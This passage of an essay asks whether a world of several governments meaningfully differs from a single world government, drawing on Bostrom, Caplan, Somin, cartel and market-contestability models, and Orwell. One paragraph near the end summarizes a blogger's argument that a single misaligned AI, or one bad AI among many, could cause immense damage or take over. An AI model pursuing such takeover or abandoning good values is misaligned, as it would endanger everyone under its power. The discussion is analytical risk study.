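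A rivalry can also end in conquest. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's comparison of the present with ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when many worldviews competed and none had yet won. Schliesser notes that MacAskill elsewhere writes of a "single global culture", which sounds more like Hanson. He adds that the Hundred Schools era is also known as the Warring States period. The Chinese states were stuck in a competition that none could safely leave, yet their thinkers disagreed about almost everything. The competition ended in 221 BC, when Qin conquered all the other states.

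I think this case shows that the argument conflates what rivalry can lock in with what a singleton could. Rivalry can lock in how states treat each other and leave nearly everything else open, including which states exist, who rules them and what people believe. A ruler with no rivals could try to lock in those things too.

The two situations also differ in who wants them to continue. In an arms race, every government might prefer that all of them disarm. If someone invented a reliable way to check for hidden warheads, they might gladly use it. A dictator who keeps the world from changing wants it to stay as it is, and would probably suppress any invention that threatened to change it.

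The argument still has some force for people who mainly care about survival, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would be as permanent as any dictatorship, whether or not anybody wanted it.

### Borders most people cannot cross

The commenter on *multilateral lock in* also suggests that competition could push countries to make themselves attractive to migrants, which would usually benefit their own citizens too. This only works if people can move between countries, and the fourth claim is that most people can't. For them, according to this claim, living in a world with two hundred governments is much like living under a single one.

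Relatively few people live abroad, though the number almost doubled between 1990 and 2024. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' migration agency, puts the number of international migrants in mid-2024 at 304 million, or about 3.7% of the world's population. Destatis' *304 million migrants worldwide* (2025) gives 154 million, or 2.9%, for 1990.

Many more people would like to leave their countries than have left. In Gallup's 2025 survey of over 144,000 adults in 140 countries, reported by Ray and Pugliese in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, 15% said they would ideally like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. That is an estimated 900 million people worldwide, or about three for every current migrant. The share was 33% in sub-Saharan Africa and 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean. About 134 million people named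 the United States as their first choice. This equals roughly two-fifths of its present population, so it is hard to imagine any American government admitting them all.

The barriers are also unequal. IOM finds that legal ways to migrate have expanded more for people from richer countries and remain constrained for people from poorer ones. More than 120 million people were displaced at the end of 2024, but most displacement, even from war and disaster, takes place within countries.

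These figures support the view that hundreds of millions of people would like a different government, or at least a different country, and don't have one. They don't quite establish that most people are trapped. About 85% of adults did not say that they wanted to move, and Ray and Pugliese stress that wanting to move is different from intending to. But a person who is happy at home may be just as unable to leave as one who is desperate to go, and the survey doesn't measure whether people are able to leave.

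A closed border still differs from having no other country to flee to. According to IOM, restrictions don't stop migration but shift it onto irregular and more dangerous routes, so some people still get through. Governments also change their minds. In 2022 the European Union gave Ukrainians who fled the Russian invasion the right to live and work in its member states, and more than four million people took it up. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that a global tyranny might leave no escape. There would be no outside government to let people in. Another country may also matter to people it never admits, since it can resist their own government or outlast it.

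### Which features of a singleton the claims capture

| Claim | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules converge | Similar rules in most countries, and pressure on holdouts without a ruler | Any power to make a holdout comply, and coordination where breaking ranks would pay |
| Global institutions govern | Decisions from above that weak states find very hard to refuse | Supremacy over the great powers, and taxes and an army of its own |
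| Rivalry locks the world in | An arrangement that nobody can easily leave or change | A single agency that keeps it in place, and the ability to solve coordination problems |
| Borders are closed | Life under one government, with no practical way out | The absence of any other government that could let people in or outlast their own |

These resemblances apply to different people, so a defender of the comparison can't simply add them together. The IMF can dictate terms to Greece but not to the United States, and closed borders confine a poor Honduran much more than a rich Canadian. In a singleton, the same agency would be above all of them.

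The claim that the world already has a government also conflicts with the claim that rivalry has locked it in, at least in their strong forms. If global institutions really governed the great powers, those powers would not be stuck in a competition that nobody can stop.

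## Why would even one alternative break the comparison?

A singleton would have nobody outside it, and none of these four resemblances includes that. The strongest form of the objection that even one alternative breaks the comparison is about why outsiders matter when a government goes wrong. Badly run countries have often improved because of something outside their borders, such as a richer neighbour, a foreign army or a place to flee to. All of these require at least one society that the government doesn't control, so the record of how bad governments ended would be a poor guide to how a bad singleton would end.

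Put this way, the objection is mostly about how long failures last. It matters much less for a singleton that never fails badly, or for everyday matters like how well a distant capital can run village schools.

### What outsiders can do about a failing state

Bostrom lists five processes that limit the damage when a single state fails. Other states might overtake it, they might invade or intervene, some of its people might emigrate, technology from elsewhere might reach it, and better societies might inspire its people to reform or rebel. He thinks none of these would operate in a bad singleton. He doesn't discuss how many other states each process needs, and the number varies.

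One competitor is enough to overtake a stagnant state, as long as the competitor isn't stagnant too. If the world had only two states and both adopted the same ruinous farm policy, neither would fall behind the other. More states make it likelier that at least one avoids the mistake, unless they all copy one another, as Hanson thinks regulators do. Even if another state overtakes the failing one, people in the failing state could stay poor for generations while the rest of humanity progresses. Bostrom worries that in a singleton "All the eggs are in one basket", and a well-run society elsewhere would reduce that risk even if nobody could reach it.

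Whether other states can remove a bad government depends more on their strength than on their number. One strong neighbour can remove a dictator whom fifty small countries without navies probably couldn't. When no state is strong enough alone, several have to act together, as the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain did to defeat Nazi Germany. If the failing state has nuclear weapons, perhaps no number of neighbours would be enough, because none would dare to invade. Foreign armies also remove good governments, as Germany's did in Norway in 1940, so intervention protects people only when the intervening state is better than the one it attacks.

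Emigrants need only one country to let them in, but a sole destination can fill up or change its policy. Having many possible destinations helps only if they don't all make the same decision. When 32 countries met at Évian in 1938 to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, almost all of them declined to take many more.

Emigration can protect a bad government as well as its victims, because unhappy people may leave instead of opposing it. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat, many of them unhappy with the government, and the government stayed in power for decades afterward. Emigration can also help bring a government down, as in 1989, when East Germany's collapse began with a mass departure through Hungary.

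A technology only needs to be invented once, so one inventive society can supply all the others. But this may not always help the people in a failing state. A dictatorship can import vaccines that improve people's lives, but it can also import cameras and face-recognition software that make it harder to resist.

A single other society can also show that a better way of living is possible. The example is most persuasive when the two societies used to be alike, as East and West Germany were. Otherwise, the government can attribute the difference to the other country's oil or climate, though this excuse gets harder to believe if ten very different countries are all doing better.

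The step from zero outside societies to one is special because none of the five can happen without an outside society, and a single one could in principle set off any of them. But it might set off none, and how much a second or a tenth would add depends largely on whether the societies are likely to fail together.

### Why a totalitarian regime would want to be alone

The economist Bryan Caplan has a more specific account of what a regime would gain by having no neighbours. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is about the extraordinarily brutal governments of the twentieth century, including those of Russia, Germany and China, which he says killed over 100 million civilians. In excerpts from a draft on the blog Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own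 people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

His answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime survives its founders only if the next leaders are just as committed to it. The regime could try to protect their commitment by shutting out the rest of the world, but it would then miss foreign science and technology and fall dangerously behind its freer rivals. If its future leaders learn from those rivals, they will also find out how much better people live there and may lose faith in the system. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A world government would not face it, because there would be no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its leaders to see. He concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government,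 and that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

One rival is enough to create the dilemma if it is freer than the regime and strong enough to make falling behind dangerous. A hundred equally totalitarian neighbours would not be enough. They might force the regime to keep up with their weapons, but a future leader who visited them would see nothing to envy. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also lists external competition as something a totalitarian regime would have to eliminate to become stable, along with internal resistance and social change. A lack of rivals therefore wouldn't be enough to make the regime stable.

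North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan. It has shut out most of the world and fallen far behind South Korea, yet power has passed from father to son twice. According to many press reports, Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, but seeing a free society firsthand doesn't seem to have demoralized him. Caplan could reply that a hereditary ruler has more to lose from reform than a party official does, or that nuclear weapons and Chinese help have made it less dangerous for North Korea to fall behind. Either way, he would be conceding that some regimes can withstand the pressure of the dilemma, even with a free and much richer country next door.

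In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate combines the chance that the world comes under a single government with the chance that such a government is or becomes totalitarian and lasts. Chances of 20% and 25% would give 5%, as would 50% and 10%.

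Caplan adds that he has never lost sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids will end in totalitarianism. But he wants people who call for countries to unite against such threats to consider that unification might be the greater threat.

### Voting with one's feet

Caplan's argument is about the worst regimes. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2017) argues that even under a democratic world government, people would lose something important, the ability to choose a government by moving. He considers this "foot voting" better in some important ways than voting at the ballot box. One vote has almost no chance of deciding a national election, so most people have little reason to learn much about politics. But a family that moves from Venezuela to Spain is certain to get a different government, so it has a good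 reason to learn about both countries first. Somin thinks a world government would also make the ballot box work worse, because voters who barely follow their own country's politics would have to judge policies for every other country too.

Somin concedes that a world government might expand foot voting within its territory by removing the barriers between today's countries. This is a larger concession than he makes it sound, because far more people would like to move abroad than have done so. A Honduran who could settle anywhere in a world federation would have far more choice about schools, policing and local taxes than she has now. She couldn't escape the federation's own decisions by moving, but she may not have much chance of escaping her own government's decisions now either.

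Somin replies that many governments restrict movement inside their own borders, and that a world government might do the same. He also doubts that a constitution could keep the provinces different for long. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central governments have gained power over time, often in crises. However, after more than a century, people in all three can still move freely between states or provinces with different laws. Somin could point out that these federations have always existed alongside other countries, so nobody knows how they would have developed alone.

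Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies to reduce the risk that they all fail together. This would help if one province failed. If the province of Bolivia ruined its economy, for example, Bolivians could move to Peru or copy Peruvian policies. It would help much less if the central government went wrong, since that government would decide whether people could move and whether the provinces could stay different.

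Even a world government that starts out democratic might become a dictatorship. Somin imagines one with a 1% chance of doing so each year, and says that this gives a 37% chance of dictatorship over a century. But 37% is the chance that the government stays democratic for the whole century. The chance of dictatorship is 63%, which makes his argument stronger.

A democracy with neighbours could have the same 1% yearly chance of failure as one without, but neighbours might make it easier to recover. Suppose a dictatorship with neighbours has a 4% chance each year of becoming a democracy again. In the long run, the country spends *f*/(*f* + *r*) of its time as a dictatorship, or 20% here, where *f* is the yearly chance of failure and *r* is the yearly chance of recovery. If the chance of recovery without neighbours is only 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%, although the democracy is no more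 likely to fail. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the real chance of recovery comes from outside. But they show how a singleton could turn out much worse than today's democracies without having worse institutions or leaders.

Somin guesses that, even if a world government existed, the chance of it becoming totalitarian within the next century or two would be far less than 50%. In the later version of his essay for the Cato Institute, he adds that such a government would have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and might use one on a rebellious city, since no other state could retaliate. He thinks fear of intervention restrains dictators to some degree today. His examples don't show that this restraint is very strong, because Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad both used chemical weapons against their own people even though other governments could have intervened.

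### Alternatives that make no difference

An alternative helps only if it differs from the government that people need protection from. Suppose a dictator rules the whole world except for one island, and his cousin rules the island in exactly the same way. Strictly speaking, this world isn't a singleton. But nobody would gain much by fleeing to the island, and its example wouldn't inspire anyone to rebel.

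Different governments can also agree to become more alike. In the Cato Institute version of his essay, Somin opposes a plan for a global minimum tax of 15% on multinational companies, because countries now compete to offer lower taxes. He expected the plan to fail without a world government, since many of the 140 governments that had endorsed it would probably not pass the laws it required. Britain, Japan and most EU countries have introduced the tax since the end of 2023, but the United States has stayed out.

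Somin's argument that we don't need a world government also creates a problem for him. He argues that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China could solve most global problems together, because cooperation between a few like-minded parties isn't hard. But if so, a few governments could also agree not to undercut each other's taxes, or to send back each other's refugees. The competition he values would then be easiest to suppress in a world with only two or three alternatives.

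An alternative also has to survive. If a free government ruled the island but the world's dictator could take it within a week, the islanders would have to avoid annoying him, and would probably start by turning away his critics. They might still keep a decent society going for a long time, which would be worth a lot to them and perhaps to humanity's future, but much less to people on the mainland.

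Emigrants have to be able to reach the other society, whereas reformers may only need to know about it. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the rulers of Oceania try to prevent both. The average citizen never sees anyone from the rival superstates except prisoners of war, and is forbidden to learn foreign languages. According to a banned book in the novel, a citizen who met foreigners would discover that they were much like him and that most of what he had been told about them was lies. If Orwell is right, seeing even an identical rival society could weaken the regime, because the regime depends on lies about that rival.

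Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6* finds it more plausible that the leaders are paranoid than that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger the system. The post is on the same blog as Caplan's excerpts, but it looks hard to reconcile with his dilemma, in which outside influences are a serious danger. Both could be right if it matters who sees the outside world. A future party leader who loses faith can change the system, while a factory worker who does mostly has to keep quiet. Bostrom also hopes that better societies will inspire revolutions, which would require many ordinary people to hear about those societies.

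### Rivals that make governments harsher

Outsiders can also do harm. In the comments on Caplan's draft at Econlib, a reader named Herb Kahler proposes a planned, democratic world federation. Another reader, James, objects that politicians already ignore constitutional limits, and expects they would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Kahler answers that without other governments, a would-be dictator would also lose his usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers, an external enemy. He mentions that Hitler could blame Germany's condition on reparations imposed from abroad, and Castro could point to the United States. He adds that the federation would have police but no regular army for a dictator to corrupt.

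Kahler is surely right that people put up with conscription, censorship and secret police more willingly when they are afraid of war. But rulers can find enemies at home too. Stalin blamed saboteurs for Soviet economic failures, and a world dictator could do the same. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan claims that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to keep the rulers in power, and that most of it was meant to turn normal people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. A dictator with no foreign enemies could still want to do that.

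The harm also depends on what the rival does. A dictator can frighten his people much more easily with a large army on his border than with a country that prospers quietly elsewhere, like New Zealand. Unfortunately, the country with the army is also the one that could invade and remove him, while a country like New Zealand can only offer a good example. Two of the processes on Bostrom's list can therefore work against each other, because an outsider strong enough to intervene may make the regime harsher for decades without ever intervening.

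### Whether badly run states lose anything

Part of the case for alternatives is that governments compete rather like businesses. Somin says they try to attract companies, investment and productive workers, and a successful innovator can get ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. But while a bakery that sells bad bread loses its customers and closes, it is less obvious what happens to a country with bad policies.

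Before the First World War, Argentina was one of the world's richest countries per head, and over the following century many others overtook it. No other country took over its territory as a result. Bad policy harmed ordinary Argentines a great deal, but it isn't clear that it harmed the people who made the policy nearly as much. Natural selection works because poorly adapted animals leave fewer descendants. States rarely disappear now, so nothing comparable removes the badly governed ones.

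A country that falls behind does lose influence over the rest of the world. This can push its government to change course only if the leaders care about influence, understand that their own policies are to blame, and expect to be in office when the loss takes effect. A president who has to win an election next year may reasonably care more about the price of petrol. Military threats are harder to ignore. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers transformed their country within a few decades. But military pressure also brings all the burdens of preparing for war.

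Voters might instead discipline their government by voting it out when they see a neighbouring country doing better. Governments would then be competing to please voters, and a democratic singleton could have elections too. Its voters couldn't compare it with a foreign country, but they could compare one province with another or the present with the past. Comparisons with foreign countries can also mislead people. When the Soviet economy seemed to be growing faster than Western ones, many Western intellectuals came to favour central planning.

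If competition between states does little to improve how they govern, a singleton might run its tax offices and railways about as well as today's governments do. That would undermine Somin's argument about economic policy. But other countries can matter to people even when they don't improve how a government runs things day to day. Argentina's neighbours and trading partners did little to correct its economic policies. But after the army seized power in 1976, many thousands of Argentines escaped abroad. The generals gave up power in 1983, the year after they lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands.

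## Is one alternative enough, or does it depend on how many and of what kind?

Economists have long modeled what happens to a monopolist's customers when a first competitor enters the market. These models apply to governments only by analogy, because governments, unlike firms, can force people to pay. But they are a good way to check whether going from no alternatives to one must matter more than going from one to two, or from two to two hundred.

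### What a first competitor does to the price

Suppose people buy a quantity *Q* of some good when its price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, and each unit costs 20 to make. A monopolist's profit is (100 − *Q* − 20)*Q*, which is highest when *Q* is 40, so the monopolist charges 60 and makes 1,600. In the analogy, the good is government, and the price is whatever rulers take in return, such as taxes and conscription. The markup of 40 is the extra they can take because their subjects have nowhere else to go.

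When a rival with the same costs enters in Joseph Bertrand's model, the two sellers compete on price and everybody buys from the cheaper one. If one charges 60, the other can charge 59 and take all the customers, so they undercut each other until the price reaches 20. Adding more sellers doesn't lower the price further. If governments competed like this, the objection would be right, because one alternative would have the same effect as many.

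In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Each of *n* sellers produces 80/(*n* + 1), its most profitable output given what the others produce, and the price is (100 + 20*n*)/(*n* + 1). With two sellers, the price is 46.7. The first rival lowers the price by more than any later rival does, but two-thirds of the monopolist's markup remains.

Two sellers might also agree to charge 60 and split the customers, so that each earns 800 a year. Either could cheat by charging 59, which would bring in almost 1,600 for one year. If the other seller then cut its price to 20 forever, the cheater would earn nothing more. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as each seller values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With *n* sellers, that minimum rises to 1 − 1/*n*, which is 80% for five sellers and 99.5% for 200. Extra sellers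 therefore help customers mainly by making an agreement harder to keep.

| Number of sellers | Competing on price | Choosing quantities | Colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 46.7 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 33.3 | 60 |
| 200 | 20 | 20.4 | 60 |

Bertrand's result also requires a rival that can serve everyone who wants to switch, and few countries could do that. Suppose the rival can supply only 2 units and always sells them. The other seller then does best by charging 59, so nearly all of its customers are barely better off than before. Similarly, a country that admitted a few percent of a dictator's subjects might save their lives, but the dictator would have little reason to treat everyone else better.

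But the analogy probably understates the danger of having no alternatives. The monopolist stops at 60 because some customers would rather go without than pay more. People can't easily go without government, so a ruler with no rivals might be able to take much more than the monopolist in the model. A first alternative could therefore be worth more than it is in the model.

### Governments that agree not to compete

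In *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, Acharya and Lee (2018) apply this kind of model directly to governments. Two rulers sit at opposite ends of a line, with people living all along it. Each ruler offers protection, courts and other services, and can charge different prices in different places. The services are worth the same to everyone but cost a ruler more to provide further from home.

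If governing at a distance is expensive enough, neither of two rulers can profitably serve anyone the other can reach. Each then charges people the full value of the services, so nobody benefits from having a second government.

As governing gets cheaper or more valuable, the areas that the rulers can profitably serve begin to overlap, and there they compete as in Bertrand's model. Suppose the services are worth 100 to everyone, and the cost of providing them rises steadily from 20 next to a ruler's own capital to 80 next to the other's. Each ruler can charge a person no more than it would cost the other ruler to serve them. People halfway between the capitals pay 50, while people next to a capital pay 80. The second government helps everybody in this example, but people near the middle benefit most.

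The rulers would do better to draw a border in the middle and stay on their own sides, where each could charge 100 everywhere. Acharya and Lee argue that the modern system of territorial states developed in Europe as such a cartel. A ruler who breaks the agreement can take the other's subjects for a while, but afterwards has to compete for people who used to have no choice. If both rulers would lose equally from competition, the agreement can last provided they value next year's revenue at least half as much as this year's. If one would lose three times as much as the other, the threshold rises to 75%, because the ruler with less to lose is more tempted to cheat.

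Their main historical case is the border between England and Scotland. Both kingdoms claimed an area called the "debatable lands", where local families played the two kingdoms off against each other. The Armstrongs, who had 3,000 armed men in 1528, stole cattle on both sides of the border and sold them on the opposite side. In 1552 a commission of two Englishmen, two Scots and the French ambassador divided the area. According to an English letter about the division, it was more likely to happen the less the borderers knew about it. Over the following decades both monarchies took power away from the border lords.

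The letter is good evidence that two hostile governments could see a common interest in leaving their subjects less choice. But the Scottish council that agreed to the division complained mostly, according to its minutes, about robbers who attacked poor people and went unpunished. A ruler who didn't care about revenue might have wanted to stop that too. The families who gained most from being able to choose between two governments were also the ones doing the robbing, so it is far from clear that ordinary borderers were worse off without that choice.

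The cartel can also keep small countries alive. When the model is extended to more than two rulers, a strong state leaves a weak neighbour alone because annexing it might wreck the strong state's agreements with everyone else. The high cost of starting a state helps existing rulers keep newcomers out. There could therefore be many long-lasting alternatives that hardly compete. The same two political scientists, Acharya and Lee, ask in *The Cartel System of States* (2022) why people can't buy public services piecemeal from competing governments. A resident of a border town might want one country's schools and the other's health service, but usually has to take both from the same government.

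This theory explains a good deal about borders, but it doesn't show that today's governments collude in everything. Somin's example of countries offering companies lower taxes is hard to reconcile with a complete cartel. The rulers in the model care only about revenue, but an elected government may cut taxes because voters want it to.

### Competitors that do not exist yet

A monopolist with no actual rival might still behave well because a rival could enter the market. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, sets out a theory he developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. A market is perfectly contestable if new sellers face no disadvantage compared with existing ones and can leave without losing what they spent to enter. If a monopolist in such a market charges 60, a newcomer can charge 59, take the profit and leave before the monopolist responds. To prevent this, the monopolist has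 to charge 20 even while it is the only seller. If it also had fixed costs of 700 a year, it would have to charge 30, just enough to cover them.

Baumol still finds a sharp difference between markets with one seller and markets with two. A lone seller in a contestable market has some incentive to set the best possible price, but might not do so. Once two or more firms sell the same product, the price has to equal the cost of making one more unit. This is because a newcomer who wants to sell slightly more than a monopolist must find extra buyers, which may mean cutting the price a lot. With two sellers, the newcomer can take all of one seller's customers and a few of the other's. Baumol concludes that "two firms can be enough to guarantee optimality", which is the closest economic theory comes to the objection.

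He also admits that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and government must be one of the least contestable businesses. Rebels who want to found a state need an army, courts and tax collectors, and they can't sell these and withdraw if they lose. A singleton could also, by definition, stop them.

A singleton could still have competition over who runs it. An opposition party that wins an election takes over the existing army and tax office, so it doesn't have to build its own. If it loses, its leaders can usually try again. Elections could therefore put some pressure on the rulers of a democratic singleton, even with no independent government anywhere. The weakness is that the incumbents run the state that counts the votes, and if they refused to leave, there would be no outside government to intervene.

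In *The Historical Evolution of Polities*, the economic historian Douglass North treats domestic and foreign rivals together. He extends the theory of the state from his 1981 book, in which a ruler provides protection and enforces property rights in return for taxes. How good a bargain the subjects get depends partly on the "closeness of substitutes", meaning how well a rival, foreign or domestic, could take over and provide the same services or better ones. On this account, a rival's importance depends on how easily he could take the ruler's place, so one popular general might worry a ruler more than ten foreign kings who couldn't get an army across the mountains.

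In North's 1981 account, such competition typically gives rulers a reason to choose inefficient property rights, because they have to please whoever could most easily support a rival. A duke with a castle near the frontier might avoid paying taxes, for example, and peasants further inland would have to make up the difference. So an alternative that only the duke can use may leave most people worse off than having no alternative.

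### The chance that every government goes bad

Alternatives are also a form of insurance. If one government became a tyranny, people might be glad of a second, even if the second had done nothing to improve the first. How much this insurance is worth depends on the chance that both governments go bad.

If each of two governments has a chance *p* of going bad, the chance that both do is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If *p* is 20%, there is a 20% chance under a singleton that everyone lives under a bad government. With two governments, that chance is 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1.

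People mostly need an alternative when their own government has already gone bad, so the chance that the other government is still good in that case may be more useful. This chance is 80% if ρ is 0 and 40% if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, it is zero, because the second government is good only when the first one is too, so it is never any use as a refuge.

Each additional government reduces the risk by less than the one before. If failures are independent, the chance that all the governments are bad falls from 20% with one government to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The first alternative therefore removes four-fifths of the risk. This result favors the objection much more than Cournot's model does, since the first rival in that model removes only a third of the markup.

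Extra governments also can't protect people against something that ruins all governments at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an ideology takes over every country, and that otherwise each government independently has a one in nine chance of going bad. Each government then has a 20% chance of going bad overall. The chance that all of them are bad is about 11% with two governments and still 10% with two hundred.

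Real governments sometimes fail for shared reasons. Between 1922 and 1939, Italy, Portugal, Poland, Germany, Austria and Spain all became dictatorships, and some of their leaders openly imitated or helped one another. If regulators around the world follow one elite consensus, as Hanson thinks, their mistakes are also correlated. But a correlation in one area needn't extend to others. For example, two countries that copy each other's aviation rules could still have very different chances of ending up with a secret police.

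### The chance that one government causes a catastrophe

Alternatives are less attractive if any one of them could destroy everything. If each of *n* agencies independently has a chance *q* of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises with every agency added. The table assumes that each government has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of going bad, and that all these events are independent.

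| Independent governments | All of them go bad | At least one causes a catastrophe | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

On these invented numbers, three governments are safest, and a world with 24 or more is more dangerous than a singleton. If each government had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, two would be safest, and if the chance were 0.1%, five would be. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than worldwide tyranny would give extinction more weight, which would favour fewer governments.

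However, the two risks can depend on different numbers of governments. New Zealand can take in refugees from a tyranny, but it has no nuclear weapons, so it can't start a nuclear war. On these assumptions, a world with two hundred possible refuges, only nine of which have nuclear weapons, should have a catastrophe risk of about 8.6%, not 86.6%. If some technology let every small country kill billions of people, the case for having many independent countries would be much weaker.

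Correlation has the opposite effect on the risk of catastrophe. If all the governments would cause a catastrophe in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk stays at 1% no matter how many there are. Governments that think alike therefore offer little protection against tyranny but might be less likely to include one reckless outlier.

The formula also assumes that other agencies neither stop a catastrophe nor provoke one. The blogger Beren considers both possibilities for future AI systems, comparing a world with one dominant AI to a world with many. The designers of a single dominant AI have to get its values right at the first attempt, whereas in a world with many AIs, people can learn from an early failure and improve the next system. The other AIs can also contain one that has bad values, much as societies contain criminals, if defending is at least as easy as attacking. But if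 attacking is much easier, that one AI could do immense damage or take over.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose the other governments stop 90% of the catastrophes that one would otherwise cause. Ten governments then have a combined risk of just under 1%, about the same as a singleton with nobody to stop it. Two hundred still have a risk of about 18%. Beren also mentions the slower danger that competition might push AIs that started out with good values to either abandon them or lose out to AIs that care less about people.

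Rivals can also provoke the violence they might otherwise prevent, although more rivals don't always mean more violence. In Bueno de Mesquita's model of armed groups competing for territory (*Factional Conflict*, 2017), additional factions make fighting more frequent but less intense. Fighting is less intense because each faction has less to gain from conquest when many competitors will remain afterwards. It is more frequent because the factions' potential gains are more equal, which makes them less likely to give up territory without a fight. Expected violence can therefore rise or fall as factions are added. Less intense fighting may be little comfort where nuclear weapons are concerned, since even a small nuclear war would be terrible.

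### What makes an alternative count

The number of alternatives people need differs between these models, but in all of them some alternatives are worthless. The four conditions that seem to matter most are that an alternative is independent, different, able to survive, and open to people who want to leave.

A government needs more than its own flag and army to be independent of another. If it has agreed not to compete for the other's subjects, it is independent in law but puts no more pressure on the other government than a colluding firm puts on its partner. Governments that make their own decisions can also fail together. Even two enemies might adopt the same mistaken economic theory and ruin themselves in the same decade. Britain and France, by contrast, were close allies in 1939, but Britain didn't fall when France did the next year, so General de Gaulle had somewhere to go.

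An alternative also has to differ in the way that matters to the people who need it. For a persecuted religious minority, a country with freedom of worship would be a great improvement even if its taxes and schools were identical to those at home, while much better schools would be no help if the persecution were the same. So no single list of alternatives holds for everybody, and a gay man in Uganda would draw up a different one from a businessman in Venezuela.

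Competition sometimes eliminates the most unusual competitors, leaving less variety among the survivors. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, describes how territorial states, independent cities and leagues of cities competed for the wealth of Europe's long-distance trade. The cities did very well at first but had lost out by about the middle of the seventeenth century. Spruyt attributes this partly to territorial rulers' greater ability to centralize authority, stop their members from defecting and make promises that other states believed. This does not show that people preferred to live under territorial states, because a league of cities might have been pleasant to live in but bad at stopping its members from defecting during a war.

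Openness depends on which people can use an alternative, as well as on how many can. A rival power undermining a settled order may offer its help to rulers instead of to their subjects. *Goods Substitution and the Logics of International Order Transformation* describes how President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine abandoned an agreement with the European Union in November 2013 in favour of closer economic ties with Russia. Having a second supplier gave Yanukovych more freedom, but it did much less for the Ukrainians who wanted the agreement and filled the centre of Kyiv to protest. When he lost power three months later, he was able to flee to Russia.

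An alternative doesn't have to meet all four conditions to be of some use. For example, a country that will probably be conquered in ten years can still save the people who pass through it before then.

### Three superstates and no protection

George Orwell's superstates show that having several alternatives may help little. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), he observed that five states had been able to wage a large-scale war in 1939, but only three still could, and eventually perhaps only two would. He foresaw two or three enormous states, each with atomic weapons, dividing the world between them. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), these are Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia. They fight constantly over a region around the equator, changing sides from time to time, and even two of them together can't defeat the third.

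The three governments in this world are all the same kind of tyranny. Each has two alternatives that seem likely to last, but in terms of the probability model all three have already failed, so it hardly matters how many there are.

The banned book in the novel gives a further reason why these rivals don't restrain each other. In the past, a government that lost touch with reality risked losing a war, so it had to get at least some things right. A government that believed two and two made five would build guns that didn't work. Since none of the superstates can be conquered, their rulers can safely be inefficient and believe almost anything. This complicates the condition that an alternative must be able to survive, because whatever makes a free country impossible to conquer, such as nuclear weapons, can do the same for a neighboring tyranny.

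Readers of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* never find out for certain whether Eurasia and Eastasia exist as described, because everything the characters know about the world comes from the Party that rules Oceania. The Party might be a world government that has invented its enemies. If so, Winston Smith, the main character, would be living under a singleton, and his daily life would be the same.

Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 4* finds Orwell's scenario fairly credible for someone writing in 1948, since the Soviet Union might well have taken over Western Europe if British and American forces had suddenly left. The Cold War had two main sides instead of Orwell's three, but they were very different, and around three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In 1955, a family in East Berlin could take a train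 to the western half of the city, where another government would let them stay.

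## How many alternatives does today's world have?

That East Berlin family needed only one other government. The number of alternatives people have today depends on what one counts. There doesn't seem to be an established index of how close a world is to being a singleton, but political scientists have several measures of how unevenly states share power. They built most of these for other purposes, such as explaining wars, and the measures give very different results.

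### Counting states and counting poles

The simplest measure is the number of sovereign states. The United Nations has 193 members, and adding Taiwan, Kosovo, Palestine and the Vatican brings the total to 197. This measure ignores size, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts as much as China.

The number of states is also not entirely clear-cut. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, ask whether Austria, which Nazi Germany had absorbed, was a nonexistent state or a state with no power between 1939 and 1944. The Marshall Islands raises a milder version of this question today, because it governs itself but leaves its defence to the United States.

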